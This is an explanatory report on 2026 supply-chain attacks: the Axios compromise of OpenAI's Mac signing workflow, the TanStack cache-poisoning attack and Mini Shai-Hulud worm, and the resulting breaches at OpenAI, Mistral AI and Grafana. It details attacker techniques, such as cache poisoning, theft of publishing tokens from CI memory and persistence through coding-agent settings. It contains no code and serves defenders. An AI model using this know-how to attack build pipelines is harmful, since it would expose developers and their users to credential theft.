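A build system needs the private key for signing and a separate set of credentials for notarization. OpenAI's workflow had access to both.

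| What the thief has | What the thief could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key | Sign any program as OpenAI | Macs block the program by default unless Apple has notarized it |
| The notarization credentials | Submit software to Apple through OpenAI's account | The thief cannot produce OpenAI's signature |
| Both | Make a fake OpenAI app that opens after the usual prompt | Apple scans the app and keeps a record of it |

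Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* explains that anyone in an app's distribution chain can have it notarized, not just the developer who signed it. A thief with only OpenAI's signing key might therefore have been able to get apps notarized through a different account.

The scan can also miss new malware because it looks for known malware. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* says that Apple can withdraw its approval of an app later, and that Macs check for this often. But some people may have opened the app by then. 9to5Mac reported that researchers at Jamf, a company that makes software for managing Apple devices, had found password-stealing malware with a valid signature and Apple's notarization.

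Even with both credentials, a thief could not have altered the apps already on people's computers or read their ChatGPT conversations. The thief would have had to persuade people to download a fake app, for example through an email or an advertisement. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, suggested that a fake could also fool the App Store. That seems unlikely, because Apple itself signs every app in the App Store.

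### How the malicious release got into the workflow

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, says that a GitHub Actions workflow used to sign Mac apps downloaded and executed Axios 1.14.1 on 31 March. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in the workflow, which referenced an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum release age for new packages.

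An action is a ready-made component that carries out one task in a workflow, such as setting up a programming language. Its publisher keeps the code in a repository, and the workflow refers to it by name and version. If the version is a floating tag, such as one meaning "the latest release of version 4", the workflow runs whatever code the tag points to at the time. Workflows that used Trivy's tags therefore ran different code after TeamPCP moved them. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository, so it always refers to the same code.

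However, a commit hash fixes only the action's own code. Many actions download npm packages while they run, and the hash does not determine which versions they get. OpenAI did not explain how the floating tag let in the new release of Axios. The action's publisher may have adopted 1.14.1 within those three hours and the tag may have moved to the updated action, in which case a commit hash would have kept the malware out. But if the action installed the newest Axios each time it ran, a hash would have made no difference.

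In the second case, even a one-day minimum release age would have excluded Axios 1.14.1, which was at most about three hours old when the workflow installed it. A strictly enforced lockfile would also have excluded it.

### Did the attackers get the certificate?

OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not" taken the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and unspecified "other mitigating factors".

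This reasoning makes sense in principle. A CI job runs in steps, and a well-designed one supplies each secret only to the step that needs it. Suppose the job installed its packages in the third step and loaded the certificate in the eighth. An install script that searched the disk and then stopped would have missed the certificate.

But the Axios script left a RAT running in the background, and the steps of a job normally share one machine. If the RAT was still running at the eighth step, the attackers could have used it to copy the certificate. A secret may also be accessible before the step that uses it. The malware that TeamPCP put into Trivy's GitHub Actions component searched the memory of CI machines for this reason, and the Axios attackers could have sent the RAT a script that did the same.

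OpenAI did not specify which operating system the job ran on. If it was Linux, the RAT would probably have crashed after sending its list of files, which would strongly support OpenAI's conclusion. But companies usually sign Mac apps on Macs, where the RAT worked.

On a Mac, the attackers would have had to notice the machine among a very large number of new infections and send it the right instructions before the job ended. The job may have lasted only minutes, although the attackers could have automated the process. When Sophos published its report, it had seen no sign of the attackers following up on their initial infections, which suggests that they were not taking data from victims on a large scale.

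Outsiders can't check OpenAI's conclusion without knowing when each step ran, whether the RAT was still active when the certificate arrived, and how much data the machine sent to the attackers' server. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, but OpenAI's statement included none of these details. "Likely not" is a reasonable judgment given the public information, but it relies on OpenAI's own account.

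The evidence that nobody misused the certificate is better. OpenAI reviewed every notarization of software signed with it and found nothing unexpected. Apple keeps these records, so an attacker inside OpenAI's systems could not easily have erased an entry. The review does not rule out theft, since a thief could have kept the key for later or used it to sign software never sent to Apple.

### Replacing the certificate without breaking the apps

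A private key still works after someone copies it, so OpenAI could not tell from the key whether it had been copied. It treated the certificate as compromised, signed new versions of its Mac apps with a new certificate, and checked that nobody had altered the versions it had already published. It said the incident did not affect user data, passwords, API keys or its apps for other operating systems.

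Making a new certificate does not disable the old one; Apple has to revoke the old one. The Eclectic Light Company's *Code signatures* (2020) says that a developer needs to have a certificate revoked urgently if someone else may have had access to it. But according to Apple's *Developer ID*, apps signed with a revoked certificate can no longer be installed, and those already on a Mac will not launch. If Apple had revoked the certificate on 10 April, people who had not yet updated could have lost the use of their apps.

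OpenAI therefore delayed revocation until 8 May, which gave users four weeks to update. Meanwhile, it had Apple refuse to notarize any new software signed with the old certificate, so Macs would block new fake apps by default. Existing apps kept working because Apple had already notarized them. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found signs of misuse.

This arrangement left two gaps. Users could still override the warning and open a fake app, as people sometimes do when they want a program. Also, before the block took effect, a thief with the certificate might have been able to get a fake app notarized. The malware ran on 31 March, and OpenAI announced the block ten days later without saying when it had begun. OpenAI's review of the notarization records is the main reason to think that nobody got a fake app notarized.

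Some users missed the deadline, and heise online's *Alleged malware* reported that macOS was moving old copies of ChatGPT to the trash with a malware warning. After the TanStack attack in May, OpenAI was replacing its certificate again, and its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* gave Mac users a new deadline of 12 June.

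## How TanStack's own release system published malware, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages through the automated release workflow of TanStack, a popular family of open-source libraries for building websites. Code running inside the workflow could obtain permission to publish, so the attacker did this without stealing a maintainer's password or an npm token. The releases contained a worm, malware that copies itself, which then infected packages from other publishers, including Mistral AI.

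### The Shai-Hulud worms of 2025

The TanStack malware worked much like two npm worms from 2025, both called Shai-Hulud. The first appeared in September. According to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, it logged in to the npm registry with a token from the infected machine, found the token owner's other packages, added its own code to them and published the infected versions. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) put the September worm's total at about 180 packages.

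The second worm spread much further. It appeared on 24 November 2025 and infected 796 packages through 1,092 malicious versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Together those packages had over 20 million downloads a week. The worm ran from an install script and could infect up to 100 packages with each token it found. It numbered every malicious release as a bug fix so that version ranges would accept it. It also copied its code from the machine it was running on, so nobody could stop it by shutting down a central server.

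This worm published its victims' credentials in public GitHub repositories. If it found no GitHub login on a machine, it searched for one it had stolen from another victim and used that account instead. Datadog Security Labs counted more than 500 affected GitHub users but called this a lower bound, because one account could hold the data of several victims. If the worm could neither send out the stolen data nor spread, it tried to delete everything in the user's home folder.

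Both worms spread using npm tokens that developers had left on their machines. TanStack used trusted publishing, which does not require a stored token, so the attacker had to get code into the release workflow.

### An outsider's code in a trusted workflow

Anyone can copy a public project on GitHub, change the copy (called a fork) and propose the change to the original project as a pull request. Maintainers like to run automated checks on a pull request before reading it, but many checks run the stranger's code. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests limits the danger by withholding the project's secrets and requiring a maintainer's approval for first-time contributors. A second trigger, called pull_request_target, runs the workflow in the context of the original project and skips the approval. GitHub intends it for jobs that do not need to run the proposed code, such as adding labels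 and comments.

TanStack used the second trigger for a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would increase the size of its finished code. The workflow had to build the changed version, which meant running code from an outside contributor. The workflow's author had seen the danger and split the work into two jobs. One built that code with read-only permissions, and the other posted the result as a comment.

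According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, on 10 May the attacker forked the repository of TanStack Router, which handles navigation between a website's pages, and renamed the fork to make it harder to find. At 10:49 UTC the next day, the attacker opened a pull request that supposedly simplified part of the build. The ordinary test workflow never ran because nobody approved it, but the size check started immediately. At 11:11 the attacker added the malicious code to the pull request, and the size check ran it.

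The attacker had evidently been experimenting. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* reports at least eight uploads to the fork, in two attempts over about half a day.

### How the malware reached the release

The read-only permissions stopped the job from changing TanStack's source code, but they did not apply to the workflow cache because GitHub Actions saves the cache at the end of a job with a separate internal credential. Because this job ran in the context of the original project, it saved to the same cache that the release workflow used.

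The malicious code altered the stored packages and filed them under the label that the release workflow would look for. GitHub saved this 1.1 GB cache entry at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker replaced the code in the pull request with an exact copy of TanStack's current code, closed the pull request and deleted the branch. Anyone who opened the pull request afterward would have seen no changes. GitHub's audit log would not have shown the tampering either, because it does not record cache writes, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*.

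Nothing more happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, as designed, and ran the attacker's files while building the packages. A minute later the maintainer accepted another fix, and a second run began with the same files.

The release workflow had permission to request OIDC tokens because trusted publishing requires it. The malware read a token from the memory of the program that runs GitHub Actions jobs, then used it to publish directly to npm. npm accepted the token because it was genuine and named the right repository and workflow. One new version of each package appeared at 19:20 and another at 19:26. The malware had also broken TanStack's tests, so both workflow runs failed and skipped their own publishing step.

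TanStack concluded that the attack needed all three weaknesses. The size check treated the pull request as untrusted, but the cache did not separate the pull request's files from the project's own. The release workflow then used whatever was in the cache without checking it, and npm accepted packages from any code in that workflow that could present its token. This allowed a stranger's code to publish TanStack's packages without a maintainer's approval.

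None of these techniques was new. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described cache poisoning in GitHub Actions in May 2024. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* records an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, that combined cache poisoning with the same risky trigger. The attacker had copied the memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including a comment that credited its source. TanStack admitted that it had never audited its workflows for the trigger, even though the danger was well known.

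Outsiders could also have found the weakness, because the workflow files were public. Carta (2026), in *TanStack Compromised*, said that a tool called Depi had mapped the whole route weeks before the attack and alerted its customers. That claim deserves some caution, because Carta's company promotes the tool and made the claim after the attack.

The project's security advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026), traces both batches to the trusted-publishing route. Some early reports gave the attacker more access than the evidence supports. SafeDep wrote that the attacker published the packages with a stolen GitHub token, and inferred in another report, *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), that the attacker could write to TanStack's repository. According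 to the advisory, the attacker seemed to have write access because GitHub makes code from a fork available through the original project's address, which could make a file in the attacker's fork look as if it came from TanStack.

### Malicious packages with valid attestations

In the Axios attack, a careful user could have noticed that the malicious release lacked the usual trusted-publishing record. The malicious TanStack releases had both that record and valid provenance attestations. In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi (2026) called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI workflows.

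The attestations labeled the packages as Build Level 3 under SLSA, a standard that grades how well a build process resists tampering. They correctly listed TanStack's repository, main branch and release workflow. The malware could use the workflow's identity to get a certificate from the public service that signs attestations, just as a legitimate release would, so it did not need to forge a signature. A tool that checked only the signature and these names would have accepted the packages.

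The attestation did identify the exact workflow run, and anyone who looked it up would have found that the run had failed before its publishing step. Hardly anyone checks this before installing a package, but a registry or security tool could do it automatically. TanStack suggested detecting releases from unexpected workflow steps. It also suggested going back to tokens, this time short-lived ones, and having a person review each release.

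The packages themselves were easier to spot. Kurmi compared one with its clean predecessor and found that the download had grown from 190 KB to 905 KB, mostly because of a single file of scrambled code.

### What the malware did

Each malicious package listed an optional dependency at the misleading GitHub address. npm downloaded the dependency and ran its install script, which launched the malware and then failed by design. npm ignores such failures when a dependency is optional, so the rest of the installation continued and the dependency did not appear among the installed packages.

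The malware then looked for credentials in more than 100 places. Kurmi's list of targets includes cloud keys, SSH keys, GitHub and npm tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, messaging apps, command histories and the settings of AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Kiro. On GitHub's Linux machines, the malware also searched memory for hidden secrets, as the Trivy malware had in March.

The malware sent the results through Session, an encrypted messaging network with many legitimate users. This route used no attacker-owned server that could be seized, although a company could block Session's addresses. The malware also sent data through GitHub, in commits disguised as routine dependency updates. The commits listed "claude" as their author, a name the attackers had also used on the fork. TanStack confirmed that this identity was fabricated and had nothing to do with Anthropic's model.

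To spread, the malware looked for an npm token that could publish without a second factor. In a CI workflow with trusted publishing, it could use an OIDC token instead, as it had at TanStack. SafeDep found malicious versions of 65 packages from the automation company UiPath and of the search engine OpenSearch's official JavaScript client, which has 1.3 million weekly downloads. The campaign also reached employees' devices at OpenAI and Mistral AI. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the campaign affected the monitoring company's GitHub environment.

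The attackers also published malicious versions of two PyPI packages, Mistral AI's Python library and Guardrails AI. Developers use Guardrails AI to check the output of language models. The malicious code in Guardrails AI ran when a program on Linux imported the package.

Nobody has explained how the attackers got the PyPI credentials. SafeDep said the npm malware did not look for any, but Kurmi's list of the files it searched includes a file where Python developers commonly keep them. The attackers could therefore have found the credentials on a machine the npm malware had already infected.

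### Hiding in editors and coding agents

The malware stayed on a developer's machine even if the developer deleted the malicious package. It changed settings so that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran it at the start of every session, and the editor VS Code ran it whenever the developer opened the affected project. On Macs and Linux machines, it also installed a background program that restarted with the computer and kept stealing GitHub tokens.

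Both tools read some of their settings from files inside the project folder, which developers often share through GitHub along with the code. According to SafeDep, the malware used stolen GitHub tokens to add the altered settings and a copy of itself to branches of the victim's repositories. It avoided certain branches, probably the main ones, where colleagues would be more likely to notice an unexpected change. Another engineer could then infect their computer by downloading an altered branch and opening it, without installing any TanStack package.

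A company therefore had to check its repositories as well as its laptops. Searching its lockfiles for the 84 TanStack versions would have missed anyone infected through a colleague's branch.

### Why revoking a token first could destroy files

Kurmi found that the malware also created a new npm token in the victim's account, with a description warning that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer, and that the code contained a routine that could do so. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, attributed the wiping to a background program that watched for GitHub to reject a stolen token. Because the two accounts name different tokens, it was safest to assume that revoking either could trigger the wipe.

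The November worm had deleted files only when it found nothing it could use. In May the threat of deletion protected the attackers' access by making it dangerous to revoke stolen credentials, which is normally the first thing a security team does. The project's advisory told users to rotate all their credentials immediately. Following that advice while a laptop was still infected could have destroyed the owner's files and the evidence of what the attackers had taken.

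Kurmi recommended isolating the machine and copying its disk before revoking any npm tokens. The background program matters here too, since it could steal the replacement for a GitHub token as easily as the original. A sensible order for an infected laptop would be:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network and stop using it.
2. Copy the disk, so that investigators have the evidence even if something later deletes the files.
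3. Revoke the credentials from a different, clean computer.
4. Rebuild the laptop, or remove the background program and the altered settings, before putting new credentials on it.

However, the stolen credentials keep working during the first two steps, and copying a disk can take hours. That may be too long if a token gives access to the company's private code. The team could instead switch the laptop off and revoke the token immediately, since a computer that is off cannot delete anything. Nobody should then start the laptop normally until investigators have copied the disk.

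The threat matters much less on a build server that GitHub discards after every job. The server holds nothing worth saving, so the company can revoke the credentials on it at once.

### Detection and the size of the campaign

An outside researcher reported the malicious packages on TanStack's GitHub page at about 19:50. TanStack describes this as 20 minutes after publication, but its own timeline shows about 30 minutes after the first batch and 24 after the second. TanStack attributed the quick report partly to luck. If the malware had not broken the tests, the normal publishing step would have run and produced less suspicious packages, which might have gone unnoticed for hours. TanStack had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases.

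Removing the malware took longer than detecting it. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package version if other packages depend on it, and this rule covered nearly all of the affected packages. The maintainers began marking the releases as unsafe at about 21:00, but they had to ask npm's security team to remove the files. They said this let people install the malware for hours longer.

The advisory's instructions for build servers did not account for this delay. The instructions were to check jobs that had installed TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:30 UTC, which covers the time of publication but not the full exposure window. Elsewhere the advisory covered all installations on 11 May, which was safer. When TanStack published its post-mortem that day, it did not yet know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

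Estimates of the whole campaign vary, partly because the trackers counted at different times:

- Carta reported more than 47 packages on 11 May.
- The security company Aikido counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.
- SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. It said the npm releases had all appeared within five hours.

The later counts agree closely on the number of packages but less closely on the number of versions. For example, SafeDep lists four malicious versions of the OpenSearch client, while Kurmi lists one. By any of these counts, the campaign reached far fewer packages than the November 2025 worm.

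### What TanStack changed

TanStack had emptied the caches of all its repositories by 21:30 on the day of the attack. According to SafeDep, TanStack moved the size check to the ordinary pull-request trigger at 22:02 and changed the cache's label at 22:57 so that the release workflow would not use an old entry. The next morning, it turned off caching in its workflows' shared setup.

TanStack later removed the risky trigger from all its workflows and pinned the actions in them to specific commit hashes. It also stopped accepting text messages as a second login factor, although stolen logins had played no part in the attack. *After cyberattacks* (Masiero) reported that TanStack planned to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow settings and to let only core maintainers approve changes to workflows. TanStack also set a minimum release age for its own dependencies, according to *TanStack weighs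 invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* (Anderson, 2026).

These measures make it harder for hostile code to get into the release workflow, and removing the risky trigger would have been enough to stop this attack. They do less about the third weakness, because malicious code that reached the workflow another way, such as through a compromised build tool, might still request a publishing credential. The minimum release age helps by giving others time to discover a malicious tool before TanStack installs it.

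The team also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, but was reluctant because many of its maintainers had started out by sending unsolicited ones. It blamed GitHub for letting outsiders' pull requests share a cache with a project's own branches. GitHub closed that route about six weeks after the attack, according to trackr.live.

### The worm's code becomes public

StepSecurity attributed the campaign to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks in March. The web address used in the Guardrails AI attack also displayed a taunt signed with the group's name. Within a week of the TanStack attack, TeamPCP published the worm's source code on GitHub with detailed instructions. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code* reported that the group encouraged others to use the code and promised them money. GitHub removed the repositories,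 but copies had already appeared. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reported that other attackers were modifying the code.

Similar attacks continued. On 20 May, Microsoft (2026) reported that an attacker had used a maintainer's compromised account to publish malicious versions of AntV, a set of data-visualization packages. Microsoft later found a variant of the worm in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers. Anyone could now adapt the worm's code, so finding it in these packages was no longer good evidence that TeamPCP was responsible.

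## Infected employee devices at OpenAI and Mistral AI, May 2026

The worm that spread through TanStack's packages on 11 May 2026 infected two employees' devices at OpenAI and one developer's device at Mistral AI. The attackers stole some credentials from OpenAI's internal source code repositories, and OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its apps on four platforms. At Mistral, the attackers published malicious versions of the company's own packages and got into its private repositories, which the group TeamPCP then offered for sale. The same campaign reached Grafana Labs, a monitoring company, through its build servers. Grafana replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken but missed one, and an attacker used it to copy all of the company's repositories.

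### From two devices to OpenAI's signing certificates

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 13 May, two days after the malicious packages appeared. The malware had run on two employee devices in OpenAI's corporate environment, and the company then saw unauthorized activity in some of the internal repositories that the two employees could access.

OpenAI did not explain how the attackers got from the devices to the repositories, but it said the activity matched published descriptions of the worm. The worm collected GitHub tokens, so the attackers could have used the two employees' permissions to reach repositories that neither employee had ever downloaded.

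Although this access would have allowed a much larger theft, OpenAI said the attackers had taken "only limited credential material" from the repositories and no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials.

OpenAI rotated every credential in the affected repositories, not just the ones it knew the attackers had taken, because they might have seen the others. As a precaution, it also replaced the certificates it uses to sign its apps, which were in some of those repositories. The main text of its statement lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and the Q&A below it adds Android. OpenAI also isolated the two devices, ended the employees' login sessions, temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code, and hired an outside forensics firm.

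It is unclear whether the stolen credentials included the signing keys. OpenAI called the keys "impacted", which could mean that the attackers copied them or only that they had the chance to. It also did not say how the repositories stored the keys. A thief with a copy of the repository would have needed a password to use keys in encrypted files, but not keys in ordinary files.

OpenAI's certificates were in more danger in May than in March, when the malicious Axios release ran in its Mac signing workflow. After the March attack, OpenAI could argue that the malware had probably run at the wrong time to steal the certificate. In May the attackers got into the place where OpenAI kept the certificates, so timing did not protect them. The Mac certificate kept there was probably the replacement OpenAI had introduced in April, since it had planned to revoke the older one three days before the TanStack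 attack.

OpenAI again asked Apple to stop notarizing software signed with the exposed certificate, and again checked the notarization records for anything unexpected. Notarization is an Apple process, so those records can't show whether someone used the Windows or Android keys. OpenAI said it had found no malware signed with any of its certificates, but it did not describe how it had checked on the other platforms. Only Mac users had to update their apps themselves.

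### The protection that had not reached the two devices

After the Axios attack, OpenAI sped up several measures against malicious packages. It improved credential protection in its build and release workflows, set a minimum release age in its package managers, and added software to check the provenance of new packages. It was introducing these measures in phases, and the two infected devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI said the settings would have prevented the download.

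This is credible for the minimum release age. OpenAI did not say what age it had chosen, but npm removed the malicious TanStack releases within hours, so even a one-day minimum would have kept them off both devices. The provenance check might not have helped, because the releases had valid attestations.

Forty-one days passed between the two attacks. OpenAI did not explain the order of its rollout, but after malware had run in its signing workflow, it would have made sense to protect the build servers before employees' devices. Companies also have reasons to introduce a minimum release age gradually, since it can delay urgent security fixes and break projects that depend on a very recent release.

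A partial rollout protects only the machines it has reached. The worm could infect any unprotected machine that installed a malicious package during the exposure window, and it did not target particular employees. If a company's engineers install packages on 2,000 machines and 95% of those machines have the new setting, the other 100 are as exposed as before. An attacker needs to infect only one of them, provided its owner has access to the repositories the attacker wants.

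### Malicious releases of Mistral's own packages

Mistral publishes software libraries that let programmers use its models in their own programs. Mistral (2026) said in security advisory MAI-2026-002 that the worm had led to malicious releases of these libraries, and that the company's investigation had found one affected developer device. Mistral found no impact on what it called its global infrastructure and closed the investigation on 14 May.

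The attackers first published to npm, beginning at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the first malicious TanStack releases. They released three malicious versions each of Mistral's main JavaScript library and its editions for the Microsoft and Google clouds. npm had removed all nine by 01:53 the next day, 3 hours and 8 minutes after the releases began, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-JGG6-4RPR-WFH7* (2026), a copy of Mistral's npm advisory kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response center.

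These releases failed to start the malware they carried. SafeDep found that the attackers had replaced the packages' legitimate build scripts with an install script meant to start the main malware. The script looked for the malware under the file name that the attackers had used on GitHub in the TanStack attack, but the copy inside Mistral's packages had a different name. The script had only downloaded a harmless program for running JavaScript before it failed and deleted its temporary folder.

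SafeDep had reported that Mistral's packages delivered the same credential-stealing malware as TanStack's. The packages did contain the malware, but Mistral's explanation of why it never ran is convincing, even though the company had an interest in playing down the danger, because it identified a specific fault that anyone with a copy of the files could check. GitHub reviewed the advisory and rated the npm releases as low severity.

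At about 00:05 UTC on 12 May, the attackers published a working malicious version of Mistral's Python library, 2.4.6, on PyPI, where it stayed available for roughly three hours. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44736 · Pypi · Mistralai* (2026), which reproduces Mistral's PyPI advisory, explains that the attackers had added a few lines to a file that Python runs whenever a program imports the library. On Linux, these lines downloaded a second program from the attackers' server and started it in the background. They did nothing on other operating systems.

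The malicious code in the Python release, version 2.4.6, ran only when a program imported the package. It did not depend on an install script or on finding a second file inside the package, so it avoided the mistake in the npm releases. The malicious version could remain in a saved container image or a package cache and run later, so Mistral told users to search those as well.

The PyPI advisory listed the second program's behavior as unknown because nobody had analyzed it for that document, but Mistral's advisory says the program collected credentials from common locations. The PyPI release has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Microsoft was investigating it by 12 May, according to Tom's Hardware.

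Mistral normally released its Python library through trusted publishing, but the attackers bypassed it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the project's repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for version 2.4.6. The attackers must therefore have had another credential that PyPI accepted, possibly from the infected device. The Axios attackers had done so in a similar way.

### The repositories offered for sale

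A few days after the attack, a forum account using TeamPCP's name offered to sell Mistral's internal repositories for $25,000. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reported that the seller wanted a single buyer and threatened to publish everything if none came forward within a week. The listing named dozens of repositories but included no sample files or technical proof. TeamPCP also invited Mistral to buy the data and said the price was negotiable, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

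Mistral's advisory, last updated on 14 May, covers the malicious packages but not the alleged theft. Apostol noted in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* that the advisory did not confirm the group's claim. Mistral then gave journalists more information. The table combines its statement to BleepingComputer, relayed by TechRadar, with a spokesperson's comments to the French press, relayed by Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*.

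| | TeamPCP's claim | Mistral's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Access to the repositories of "mistralai" and "mistral-solutions" | Temporary compromise of a code management system on 12 May |
| Amount | About 450 repositories, 5 GB in total | No figure |
| Contents | Code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, including future projects | Only non-critical repositories, outside the core code |
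| Other systems | No claim | No compromise of hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments |

In both accounts, attackers got into private repositories. GitGuardian lists Mistral among the companies that confirmed such access. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, records that TeamPCP stole source code from Mistral. That entry cites an earlier report, so it adds little independent evidence.

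Mistral had closed its investigation on 14 May after finding no impact on its infrastructure. That finding is hard to reconcile with its later admission. Mistral may not have counted the code management system as infrastructure, or it may have meant only the systems that serve customers.

The value of the files is harder to judge. Several names in the listing suggest internal code for running and fine-tuning models, which Mistral would probably consider important. But a repository's name reveals little about its contents, and a seller would naturally show the most impressive ones. Mistral's spokesperson said the attackers had supplied an extract from one repository. It contained code for managing customers, API subscriptions, billing figures and data exports, which is commercially sensitive but is not used to train models.

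One repository's name refers to a 2025 request for proposals from the drug company Pfizer. Clubic found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Pfizer, but thought the repository might contain business documents about a large client. If so, the theft could affect Mistral's customers even though the attackers never reached the hosted services.

TeamPCP asked for $25,000, which is very little for the technology of a leading AI company. The files may have been less valuable than TeamPCP implied, or it may have wanted a quick sale before they lost their value.

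Four months later, on 17 September, someone made a similar offer of Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, and the company denied any intrusion into its systems, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May. This fits Mistral's denial, since a buyer or a member of the group could have been reselling the old files. A fraudster could also have built a convincing offer from the repository names in the first listing.

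By then, police had arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reported that Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested the men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on 26 August. According to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*, police called them "principal participants" and estimated that the group's campaign had enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials. The arrests show why a company can't rely on a thief's promise to sell stolen files to only one buyer, because copies may outlast the group that stole them.

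### How Grafana missed one credential

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems, and much of its code is public. The malware reached the company through its build servers rather than an employee's device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that the company's build system automatically installed a malicious TanStack package. The malware then sent GitHub workflow tokens to the attackers.

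Grafana Labs recorded the first malicious code on its servers one minute after TanStack's first malicious releases appeared, too soon for any security team to have warned the company.

Grafana detected the malware the same day and replaced many of its tokens. In an update on 19 May, Grafana Labs (2026) explained that it had wrongly judged one GitHub workflow to be unaffected and had missed a token as a result. The credential belonged to an automated account that Grafana used for delivering software. The company's later review gives this timeline:

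| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malware runs on Grafana's build servers and steals credentials. Grafana rotates the ones it believes are affected |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An attacker uses the missed credential to make a first malicious change to Grafana's code |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | An extortionist publishes a ransom demand |
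| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the break-in |
| 16 May, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all applications connected to its GitHub account |
| 17 May, 16:52 | Grafana works out how the attacker got in |
| 17 May, 23:23 | Grafana finishes rotating or suspending every credential the attacker might have reached |
| 18 May, 03:08 | Grafana begins a freeze on all but critical changes to its code |
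| 26 May, 10:58 | Grafana finishes reviewing past changes and starts lifting the freeze |
| 27 May | Grafana completes its internal investigation |
| 18 June | Mandiant completes an outside investigation that supports Grafana's findings |

Sixty hours passed between the first theft and the first known use of the credential Grafana had missed. Grafana acted quickly enough on 11 May, but its list of affected workflows was incomplete. It said its data at the time had suggested the rotation was complete.

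Grafana discovered the second break-in only when its security team saw the ransom demand, after the attacker had been active for two days. The attacker copied all of the company's repositories, including private code for internal tools and some features of its cloud service. Some repositories also held internal business information, such as the names and email addresses of business contacts. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's advice.

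Grafana told its users that the attacker had downloaded its code without altering it, but its own timeline lists a malicious change on 14 May and the reversal of several such changes on 17 May. Mandiant reported more narrowly, and probably more accurately, that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public projects or in the production repositories from which users receive software. The attacker may have changed other repositories to start workflows and collect more secrets, since Grafana later had to identify malicious workflow runs and the secrets they had exposed.

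The cleanup took far more work than the original rotation. Grafana scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and audited 280 applications with access to its GitHub account. Its engineers carried out 2,300 reviews of past changes in one critical repository. The company also stopped relying on long-lived tokens in its repositories. It moved each frozen repository to a system that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before lifting the freeze.

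### How the attackers used the stolen credentials

The attackers used Mistral's credentials fastest. Within three and a half hours of TanStack's first malicious release, the worm had infected a developer's device and attackers had published new packages under Mistral's name. The worm could do this automatically, so even a company that rotated its tokens the same evening might have been too late. The attackers got into Mistral's private repositories on 12 May, so Mistral had at most about a day to keep them out.

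At Grafana, more time passed between the credential theft and the second break-in, which different people may have carried out. In its timeline, Grafana distinguishes the "Shai Hulud threat actors", who stole the credentials, from the "data extortion threat actor", who demanded the ransom. TeamPCP may have passed the token to a partner, as it seems to have done with credentials from its earlier attacks. Such a delay gives defenders a chance to prevent the second break-in, but only if they replace every credential the malware could have read.

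In a statement published on 13 May, OpenAI reported no use of its stolen credentials. This is good evidence about the first two days but weaker evidence about what came later. Grafana could have reported much the same that day, because the attacker did not use the token it had missed until the following morning. OpenAI replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, a broader rotation than Grafana had done at first. However, a stolen signing key would have stayed useful for longer than a token, since OpenAI did not plan to revoke the Mac certificate until 12 June.

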